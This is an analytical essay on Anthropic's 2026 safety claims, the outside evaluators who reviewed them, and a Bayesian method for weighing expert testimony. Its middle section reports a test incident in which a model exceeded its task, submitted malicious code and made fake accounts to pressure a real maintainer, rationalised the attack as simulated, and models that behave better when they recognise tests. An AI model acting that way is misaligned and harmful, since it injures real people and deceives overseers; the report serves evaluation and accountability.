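Sacks's charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Anthropic already has outside evaluators working inside the company, so a rule requiring them would burden it less than a competitor that has none. The waiting period would first affect whichever company had the strongest model, which Dave Karpf thought in September was Anthropic. But if every company had to wait, the leader might find it easier to stay ahead.

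The power to block training is the hardest to explain as self-interest. In June the government had used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its two best models for several weeks, so the company knew how such a power could harm it. But Anthropic might prefer a law with clear criteria to more unexpected suspensions.

Some critics on the left also doubted that Amodei should design the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supported regulation but opposed leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was calling for a slowdown while preparing to sell shares and boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf's argument applies even if Amodei is sincere, because any chief executive has a conflict of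 interest when writing rules for his own industry.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a group of prominent scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short attack on the company. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first." It accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

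*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the letter by November 24. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, Gary Marcus, Nate Soares and three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed.

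A coalition this broad is unlikely to be acting for a single interest, but its members may have signed for opposite reasons. Someone who wants AI to go faster might object to Anthropic's lobbying for regulation, while someone who wants it to stop might object to the company's research. Some signers had commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on openly released models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. Most of the philosophers and mathematicians had no commercial stake, but they also had no inside knowledge of how Anthropic behaves.

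Their lack of inside knowledge matters less because outsiders can check much of the accusation in documents. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the center's three charges: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to each charge. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company wanted to show "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially" and to make companies compete on safety. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the Fortune article about the company's split with the safety movement, also quotes Steven Adler, a co-founder of Guidelight, which had helped organize the July letter that Amodei signed. Adler said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic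 was the company most likely "to get everyone killed," but readers can't tell how many people he meant or what they had seen.

Amodei's November essay can be read as an answer to the charge of racing. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company recruits better staff and its rivals copy its precautions to compete. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check that, because they would have to know how much the company would otherwise have earned.

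### What Anthropic has done

The abandoned pause commitment is the critics' strongest evidence against Anthropic's sincerity, since a promise of caution proves little if the company withdraws it when keeping it might become expensive. The decision is at least consistent with the July letter, because anyone who believes they are in a prisoner's dilemma will expect a lone pause to achieve little. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitment. Amodei's newer promise to stop if he no longer believes AI can be safe is weaker, because only he would know when that had happened.

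Anthropic's lobbying is also hard to reconcile with some of Amodei's public statements. In July, The Next Web reported that he had suggested an agency that could test the most advanced models and halt a dangerous release. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

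A month later Amodei proposed that the government be able to block risky training. Perhaps the criticism changed his mind, or perhaps Anthropic thought only a weaker bill could pass. The company may also ask for more in essays than in private. The next draft it gives Congress will be better evidence than another essay.

Anthropic's stock-market prospectus supports both sides. In it, the company warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Few companies write such warnings, but companies list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of sincerity. The share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and the new shareholders will want the company to grow.

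Those shareholders will have little power to demand it, however. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that a trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects most of the board, and that the founders control most other votes. Anthropic therefore can't easily blame the stock market if it fails to slow down. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which is a reason to doubt that they are acting mainly for money. But they can give the shares away without losing their votes, and the November statement accuses Anthropic of trying to "amass power".

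The critics could be right about the danger even if Amodei is entirely sincere. Hendrycks said the coalition feared a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which is an accusation of bad judgment more than of lying. In the terms of the mayoral experiment, he suspects a knowledge bias rather than a reporting bias.

### How Washington and the public responded

The Trump administration had argued that international rules on AI would hold the United States back against China. Altman said in July that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. On September 29, Trump and technology executives agreed to a voluntary accord that included independent audits and safeguards against AI systems gaining unauthorized access. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety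 pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive, writing that the accord encouraged steps like his plan for outside evaluators and welcoming a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither the accord nor the hotline amounts to the international means of slowing AI that the July signers requested.

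Some members of Congress wanted to do more. Representative Ted Lieu linked the July letter to his proposal for an AI "kill switch". In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, and in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, demanded a similar ban outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

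In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published on October 8, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. The public broadly agrees with Amodei about the pace, but many Americans were already worried about AI, so the poll can't show that he or the July signers persuaded anyone. No pollster appears to have published results on whether people think the executives calling for a slowdown mean it.

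## Anthropic's safety claims and the outsiders who checked them, 2026

When critics called Anthropic unsafe in November, much of the argument was about the company's motives. By then, outside evaluators had examined several of its safety claims, using documents and test records that the public has not seen. One claim was that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. A model is misaligned if it does not reliably act as its developers intend, for example if it ignores limits they set.

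### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk it assessed "very low". Less than a year later, Anthropic was slightly less reassuring about a similar risk in its *Risk Report* (August 2026).

Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It thought a model was very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had found, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser problems. It acknowledged that its models might be better at acting covertly, and might recognize tests more often, than it believed. The assessment also covered "Model 2", which Anthropic had not released to the public.

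Anthropic included Claude's review of the assessment, which is not really an outside check. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company with disclosing alarming details, including that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run. Disclosures like this make the company's account more believable, because it could have left them out.

### METR's October review

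On October 20, the nonprofit METR published its review of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". For its first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed staff.

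Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But METR believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. Each new model tends to be more capable, so limited abilities may keep the risk low only until the company trains a better model, whereas good safeguards might still work on that one.

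Even that reason is partly a matter of judgment. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on what it knew of earlier models and on a little information from Anthropic.

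Jurkovic and colleagues also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the assessment methods would detect a higher risk. METR's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislator thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the risk is low, and that METR would agree with Anthropic 90 percent of the time if the risk were low. If METR would also agree half the time when the risk was higher, its agreement should raise the legislator's estimate only to 88 percent. If METR would agree just 10 percent of the time when the risk was higher, the estimate should rise to 97 percent.

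Anthropic's internal report contained examples, withheld from the public version, that led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold these examples, since describing gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit those gaps. But anyone who read only the public version would have had too favorable a view of the monitoring.

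Readers have to trust METR about those examples, much as they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic. METR is more believable here because Anthropic knew what the examples were and could have deleted the criticism before publication, but didn't.

### What METR found with more access

Two weeks later METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much deeper access. It covered another danger in the same report, that AI might speed up AI research faster than people could manage. The evaluators again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. That is a serious disagreement, because the threshold gives no warning if the company notices too late that its models have crossed it.

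The public could check very little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

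More access therefore made METR better informed but left readers more dependent on its judgment. An evaluator can reduce this problem by reporting whether the redactions were reasonable, as METR (2026) did in March for five redactions in an earlier Anthropic report. Readers still can't see the evidence, but they learn whether an outsider thought the company had a legitimate reason to hide it.

### Two accounts of the UK test

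In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks by having them try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and discovered that agents had acted against real people and organizations. The institute's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

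In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on October 23, and each could have gained by blaming the other. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off safeguards against hacking. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had also set up the task wrongly, leaving it with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models toward more extreme methods. Anthropic had trained the model that made most of the attempts to cause damage.

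Both organizations accepted some blame. AISI wrote that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty." The company had been vaguer in August, when it told Axios that the incident showed the need for a "broader conversation" about safe testing (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

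AISI also ran experiments to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of the model's work from just before the attack, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the task.

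After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it still attacked in every sample with all 16 additions, so a company that only questioned the model would have found its answers reassuring. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by saying that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it can make misbehavior harder for monitors to catch. Anthropic had named the same problem in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), along with a willingness to do harm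 in pursuit of a narrow task.

The two October analyses agree that Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people, that AISI had left the internet connected on purpose, and that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They differ mainly in what they examined and how they explain the better behavior of newer models:

| | UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | The worst run, replays of it, and 100 new simulated scenarios | The nine runs, out of 43, in which Mythos 5 went beyond its task |
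| Why newer Claude models attacked less | Perhaps partly because they recognize tests more often | Better training |

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) identifies the main disagreement as what caused the improvement. If Anthropic is right, its newer models should also be safer in ordinary use. If AISI is right, some of the improvement may disappear when a model does not suspect it is being tested. AISI could not draw conclusions about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from its replays because the model recognized the simulation too often.

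Someone who read only Anthropic's analysis would have been too confident that training had fixed the problem, and could have mistaken it for a problem with Claude alone. AISI found that two OpenAI models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said an attack would harm real people. But a reader of AISI's October report alone would have learned little about the other eight runs, and would have needed AISI's August disclosures to learn about its mistakes in setting up the test.

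The two analyses were not fully independent, because the organizations discussed their findings. A small number of researchers at each could read the unredacted records. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had never spoken, though each could check the other's statements against the same detailed records. The organizations still disagreed about newer models after those discussions, so the disagreement probably reflects real uncertainty in the evidence. AISI also agreed to share the records with METR for a third review.

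### Who controls access and publication

METR has worked with Anthropic under several sets of rules in 2026. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final version.

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports on a Ukrainian news site, in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

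Anthropic gave up its veto over what the METR team publishes. It can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged information and model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture, but they have less access and more limited rights to publish.

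A separate agreement covers METR's investigation of incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during other tests. Anthropic gave METR wide access to records and let employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to extend it.

OpenAI announced its own agreements in November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo tests models for deception, Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. The same general terms apply to all four:

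| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scope | METR assesses risks, incidents and practices; the two sides agree on special investigations | Each assessor and OpenAI agree on it |
| Who may redact or delay | Anthropic may redact within preset categories but cannot veto | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays |
| Who pays | Unclear; METR's September evaluation was unpaid | Unclear |
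| Who may publish | METR, including its view of the redactions | Each assessor, independently |

The scope of the agreement may matter more than the redactions. Readers can see that a company has removed a passage, and METR can complain about it, but outsiders may not notice a question the company kept out of the agreement. Delays matter most just before a launch, because a warning a month later is too late for customers who have already started using the model.

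METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare their practices in a way few outsiders can. But any blind spot it has will affect what the public learns about both.

### Are the evaluators independent?

Americans trust independent experts far more than AI companies, so a company has much to gain from an evaluator's approval. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its access at any time, and it is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, such conflicts might require METR to withdraw.

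Anthropic and METR also share some funding history. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote Anthropic's 2025 risk report with three others, used to run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the Alignment Research Center. METR began as a project of that center and became a separate nonprofit in 2023. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. None of this shows that anyone influenced a review, but an auditor with a similar history would have to explain it to a client's shareholders.

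The best evidence of METR's independence is its record of criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise it. METR also says that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new weaknesses. An evaluator that only wanted to keep its access would probably have been gentler. But so far METR has agreed each time that the overall risk was low or very low, so nobody has seen what either organization would do if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

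METR also doesn't seem to need Anthropic's money, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the companies they examine or depend on them financially. Financial independence may become harder to guarantee because Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, and nonprofits that work on AI safety are obvious candidates for some of that money.

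The social ties are harder to avoid, because few people have the skills to evaluate these models and many of them have worked or studied together. Excluding everyone with friends at an AI company would probably leave less capable evaluators. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Her company is discussing an evaluation role with Anthropic, so she has an interest too. But repeatable tests would help with social ties, since an evaluator with no friends at Anthropic could rerun them and compare the results.

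Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody can judge a company while working in its offices. It also suggests that an evaluator can take a company's money and remain independent, since the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its funding from fees those banks have to pay. METR is in one respect more open than bank examiners, who usually keep their findings about individual banks confidential.

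But a bank can't send its examiners home or refuse to renew their agreement. The law lets examiners demand records, and their agencies can order a bank to change what it does. METR can only publish and complain. Ending the arrangement after a critical review would hurt Anthropic's reputation, but the company might accept that if the alternative was shelving its best model. Amodei's proposed law would require companies to have evaluators inside them. This would make the evaluators more like bank examiners only if the companies could not choose or dismiss them.

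## How much weight a claim deserves: a method for nonexperts

Most people will never see the records that METR's staff can read inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they can still estimate how much a statement from METR, a researcher or an executive should change their minds. Philosophers have worked out which qualities to look for in a speaker, and readers can use simple arithmetic to estimate how much difference those qualities should make.

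### Trust in the trustworthy

In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says she wants more trust in the trustworthy, but not in the untrustworthy. Her example, in a transcript on VoiceTube, is the people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their savings. She therefore calls it misconceived to aim simply for more public trust, as companies that do badly in polls naturally do. She adds that people have to judge trustworthiness "in particular respects".

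By that standard, a rise in public trust in AI companies is good news only if the companies have become more reliable. Outside evaluations can also be useful when they reduce trust. In the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill argued that systems of accountability can help people both to place trust intelligently and to refuse it.

### The likelihood ratio

The weight of a claim can be written as a likelihood ratio:

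P(speaker says it if true) / P(speaker says it if false)

To apply Bayes' rule, the listener turns their earlier estimate into prior odds, multiplies those by the ratio to get the posterior odds, and turns the result back into a percentage. An estimate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, because the claim is four times as likely to be true as false. The figures in all the worked examples below are invented.

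Suppose a legislator thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a new model is safe, and then its maker's chief executive calls it safe. The executive would say so 95 percent of the time if the model were safe and 60 percent of the time if it were not. The statement is therefore about 1.58 times as likely if the model is safe (0.95/0.60), which raises the odds of safety from 4 to 1 to about 6.3 to 1, or a probability of about 86 percent.

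Now suppose the legislator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company is careless about safety. A particular researcher there, whom the legislator already knows, gives up her shares so she can publicly call it careless. She would do this 5 percent of the time if the company were careless and 1 percent of the time if it were careful. The ratio is 5, which raises the legislator's estimate from 30 percent to about 68 percent.

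The researcher's statement carries weight because she was five times as likely to make it at a careless company as at a careful one, even though she would probably have kept quiet at both. The executive was much more likely to speak, but would have said nearly the same thing at either company.

Since these probabilities are guesses, it helps to try a low one and a high one. If the executive would call an unsafe model safe between 40 and 80 percent of the time, the legislator should end up about 83 to 90 percent confident that the model is safe. The executive's claim should raise the legislator's confidence only modestly across that range.

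### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, how other experts rate their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. Levy (2024) objects in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that when a dispute persists, a novice would need expertise to use any of the five well.

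A novice who can't follow the details of an argument between two experts can still notice that one answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that a polished speaker can seem better informed than they are. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to come across better than a real expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. This is a good reason to prefer written exchanges to hearings, because writing gives a hesitant expert time to answer and lets a reader check which objections got a reply.

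Ratings by other experts include degrees, prizes and jobs. Levy points out that a novice then has to decide which raters to trust, and that long disputes usually have people with excellent credentials on both sides. He is right about AI, where Hinton and LeCun, who both won the Turing Award, disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Credentials are still useful for excluding people who know little about the subject, even if they can't settle that disagreement.

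To show how interests can bias research, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Thirty-eight percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise because companies pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well. Levy replies that each side in a dispute accuses the other of bias, and that scientists who depend on grants and prestige have interests too. Even if every speaker has interests, a listener can still ask how much those interests raise the chance of a false statement, and the sums at stake are often public.

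Goldman worried more about a bias that a whole field shares, because outsiders can hardly see it. A research community that competes for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence. This could be true of people who study AI's dangers and of people who build AI, and an outsider would not discover it by asking more members of the same community.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. Once a novice has confirmed that someone is often right, that person can also vouch for others. Huang, in *Track Records*, challenges this with a computer model in which everyone can see everyone's record perfectly. Under plausible conditions, choosing whom to believe by their records made the community less accurate overall and kept it from identifying the real experts. Her result is a reason not to rely on records alone, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

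Levy concludes that novices who try to settle such disputes are judging matters beyond their competence, and that the criteria only let people extend the trust they already have to new sources. His objection is strong for a question like whether language models can lead to superintelligence, but much weaker for claims about conduct, because reading a contract doesn't require understanding machine learning. If a listener has no reason to trust one expert over another, they can stay close to their original estimate instead of picking a side.

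### When more names add weight

The weight of Goldman's remaining kind of evidence, the number of experts on each side, depends on how those experts came to agree. Suppose a listener thinks a claim is 50 percent likely to be true, then hears it from an expert who is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. The listener's estimate rises to 75 percent. If a second expert with the same ratio of 3 reached the same view independently, the ratios multiply to 9 and the estimate rises to 90 percent.

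But the second expert may just follow the first. If she would agree with him 80 percent of the time whether he was right or wrong, her agreement is no further evidence, and the estimate stays at 75 percent. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" and gives the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. If she would agree with him 80 percent of the time when he was right and 60 percent when he was wrong, the estimate rises to 80 percent.

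Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule and gives a qualified defense of judging a view by how many experts hold it. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, explains Coady's reply that people who accept an expert's view without checking it may still be good at recognizing who the experts are, which Coady calls meta-expertise. If most climate scientists rely on a few colleagues for some result, their choice of those colleagues is itself evidence.

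A numerical example supports Coady's point. Suppose a scientist answers yes to a question on which the listener has no opinion. The listener thinks the scientist is equally likely to be a real expert, who is right 90 percent of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. The answer should raise the listener's estimate that yes is correct from 50 percent to 70. A colleague who has never studied the question then endorses the scientist. She would endorse a real expert 80 percent of the time and a guesser 20 percent of the time. Her endorsement makes it more likely that he is a real expert, so the estimate should rise to 82 percent.

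Goldman and Coady therefore disagree less than they seem to. The colleague in this example follows the scientist more often when the scientist is right, as Goldman requires. Her endorsement would add nothing if the listener were already certain how reliable the scientist was.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* offers a test that is easier to use. If a listener could have predicted with certainty that two people would agree, their shared opinion deserves only as much weight as the opinion of one of them alone. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut and one woman who judges by its head movements, with each method right 90 percent of the time. When the two methods conflict, the chicken is about as likely to be male as female, even though millions of people are on one side.

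Signatures on the same letter largely fail Barnett's test. The signers endorse the same text, often rely on the same published evidence, and can usually see who has already signed. If everyone knew that 50 members of a laboratory would sign once its director did, their names add little evidence beyond the director's. Ten researchers who each describe what happened on their own team give a legislator more evidence than the last thousand names on a petition.

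### Anderson's criteria for lay readers

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, wanted criteria that anyone with a high school education and a web browser could apply. She ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to the field's active researchers and then its leaders. She counts conflicts of interest, misleading statistics, misrepresenting opponents and a history of scientific fraud against a speaker's honesty.

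Anderson also asks whether speakers hold themselves accountable to other experts. Someone who keeps repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without answering them, fails this test. A reader can notice the missing answer without knowing whether the refutation was correct. Finally, Anderson advises checking whether trustworthy experts agree. If they do, the reader should accept their view despite a few dissenters, and if they don't, the reader should suspend judgment.

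She tried the criteria on climate change, using only what a reader could find in the first few results of a web search. Surveys of experts, reviews of research and statements by scientific academies all supported the same conclusion. In one survey, 97 percent of climatologists actively publishing on the subject agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming.

AI is a harder case because experts disagree about catastrophic risk. Anderson advises suspending judgment in such cases, but a legislator still has to vote. Suspending judgment also does not mean assuming the risk is zero. A legislator who finds estimates of 2 percent and 10 percent equally believable can ask which policies would make sense at both.

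Her test of accountability also needs adjusting. She counts it against scientists if they avoid peer review or go to the press first. AI companies and their outside evaluators publish much of their most important work as reports on their own websites, so applying her test strictly would count against nearly everyone. It is fairer to ask whether a report gives enough detail for critics to repeat the work, and whether its writers answer the critics.

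Anderson herself raises the most serious objection, that people who could judge experts well often don't. She describes an experiment in which participants saw climate authors with strong academic credentials. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89 percent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values considered him a trustworthy expert, compared with 23 percent of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the author called it a low risk, the figures were 51 and 86 percent.

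Americans' views of AI scientists are less partisan so far, but the experiment suggests a check anyone can use. Before accepting or dismissing a speaker's credentials, listeners can ask whether the same credentials would have impressed them if the speaker had said the opposite.

### Why one resignation is weak evidence

The ratio for the researcher who gave up her shares was 5 because the legislator knew her before she acted. More often, people first hear of a researcher because she resigned, and they would have heard of any colleague who had resigned instead.

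Suppose a careful company has 3,000 employees, each with a 0.05 percent chance of resigning in protest in a given year. The chance that nobody does is 0.9995 to the power of 3,000, or about 22 percent, so at least one person resigns in protest in about 78 percent of years. Even if a careless company were certain to have such a resignation, learning only that someone resigned would give a ratio of 1/0.78, or about 1.3. The legislator who started at 30 percent should move to about 36 percent, instead of 68.

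Rates of protest resignation are more informative. Suppose each employee of a careless company has a 0.2 percent chance of resigning in protest in a given year, so that the company averages six such resignations a year, while a careful company averages 1.5. Exactly five in a year would be about 11 times as likely at the careless company, and exactly one would be more than 20 times as likely at the careful one. A legislator who knew that only one person had resigned in protest should therefore feel reassured, provided the others who left were free to explain why. The calculation also assumes that employees decide separately, whereas friends on the same team may leave together over a single quarrel.

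Seniority matters because few people hold senior posts. If ten people lead a careful company's safety teams and each has the same 0.05 percent chance a year of resigning in protest, one of them will do so about once in 200 years. Senior staff have also usually seen more. But they have more rivals inside the company and more offers from outside, so their true chance of leaving over a dispute is probably higher.

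Specific evidence deserves more weight than a general accusation. Any large company has somebody unhappy enough to call it careless, whether or not it is, but hardly anyone could produce a genuine memo canceling a safety test unless a manager had written one.

Companies also choose who speaks for them. A company with 3,000 employees can send its most confident scientist to a hearing, and legislators will not meet the colleagues who have doubts.

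### Advice from someone with an interest

A speaker with an interest also thinks about how the listener will react. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled this in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In an AI version of their standard example, an executive knows how safe an AI model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. After hearing from the executive, the regulator decides how freely the company may release the model, also from 0 to 1. The regulator wants this number to equal the safety value, but the executive wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, b. The executive can say anything without penalty, and the regulator cannot check it.

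The executive can't credibly give an exact number. If the regulator believed exact numbers, the executive would raise the true one. A regulator who expected this would lower the number to compensate, so the executive would raise it further, and soon the regulator would learn nothing from it. Broad categories can be credible, because claiming the next category up would often give the company more freedom than even the executive wants.

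The number of categories the regulator can distinguish is the largest N for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1. If b is 1/20, three categories give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so three are possible. If b is 1/4, two categories give exactly 1, which is too high, so only one is possible and the executive's message conveys nothing.

With b at 1/20, the least reassuring message covers values from 0 to about 0.13, the middle one from 0.13 to 0.47, and the most reassuring one from 0.47 to 1. The executive's warnings are fairly precise, while "very safe" could mean any value in more than half the scale. This is another reason to take statements against interest seriously.

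The model leaves out much of what keeps real executives honest. They testify year after year and can lose their reputation, the law may punish false statements, and inspectors or journalists may find the records. These pressures can make their statements more informative than the model predicts. The model also assumes that the regulator knows exactly how far the executive's wishes differ from the regulator's. Real regulators have to guess, because an executive who wants strict rules may sound just like one who only claims to.

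### Questions to ask, in order

A listener can turn all this into six questions. Risk claims and conduct claims call for different answers:

| Question | Risk claim | Conduct claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What exactly is the claim? | A present ability, or a forecast with a date and a number | Who did what, and when |
| 2. Can anyone check it without trusting the speaker? | Repeatable tests by outsiders | Contracts, emails, logs |
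| 3. Has the speaker seen the evidence? | Ran or studied the tests; for a forecast, has a record on similar questions | Took part, or read the original documents |
| 4. How much likelier is the speaker to say it if it is true? | Consider money, reputation, causes and the habits of the field | Consider also grudges, lawsuits and penalties for lying |
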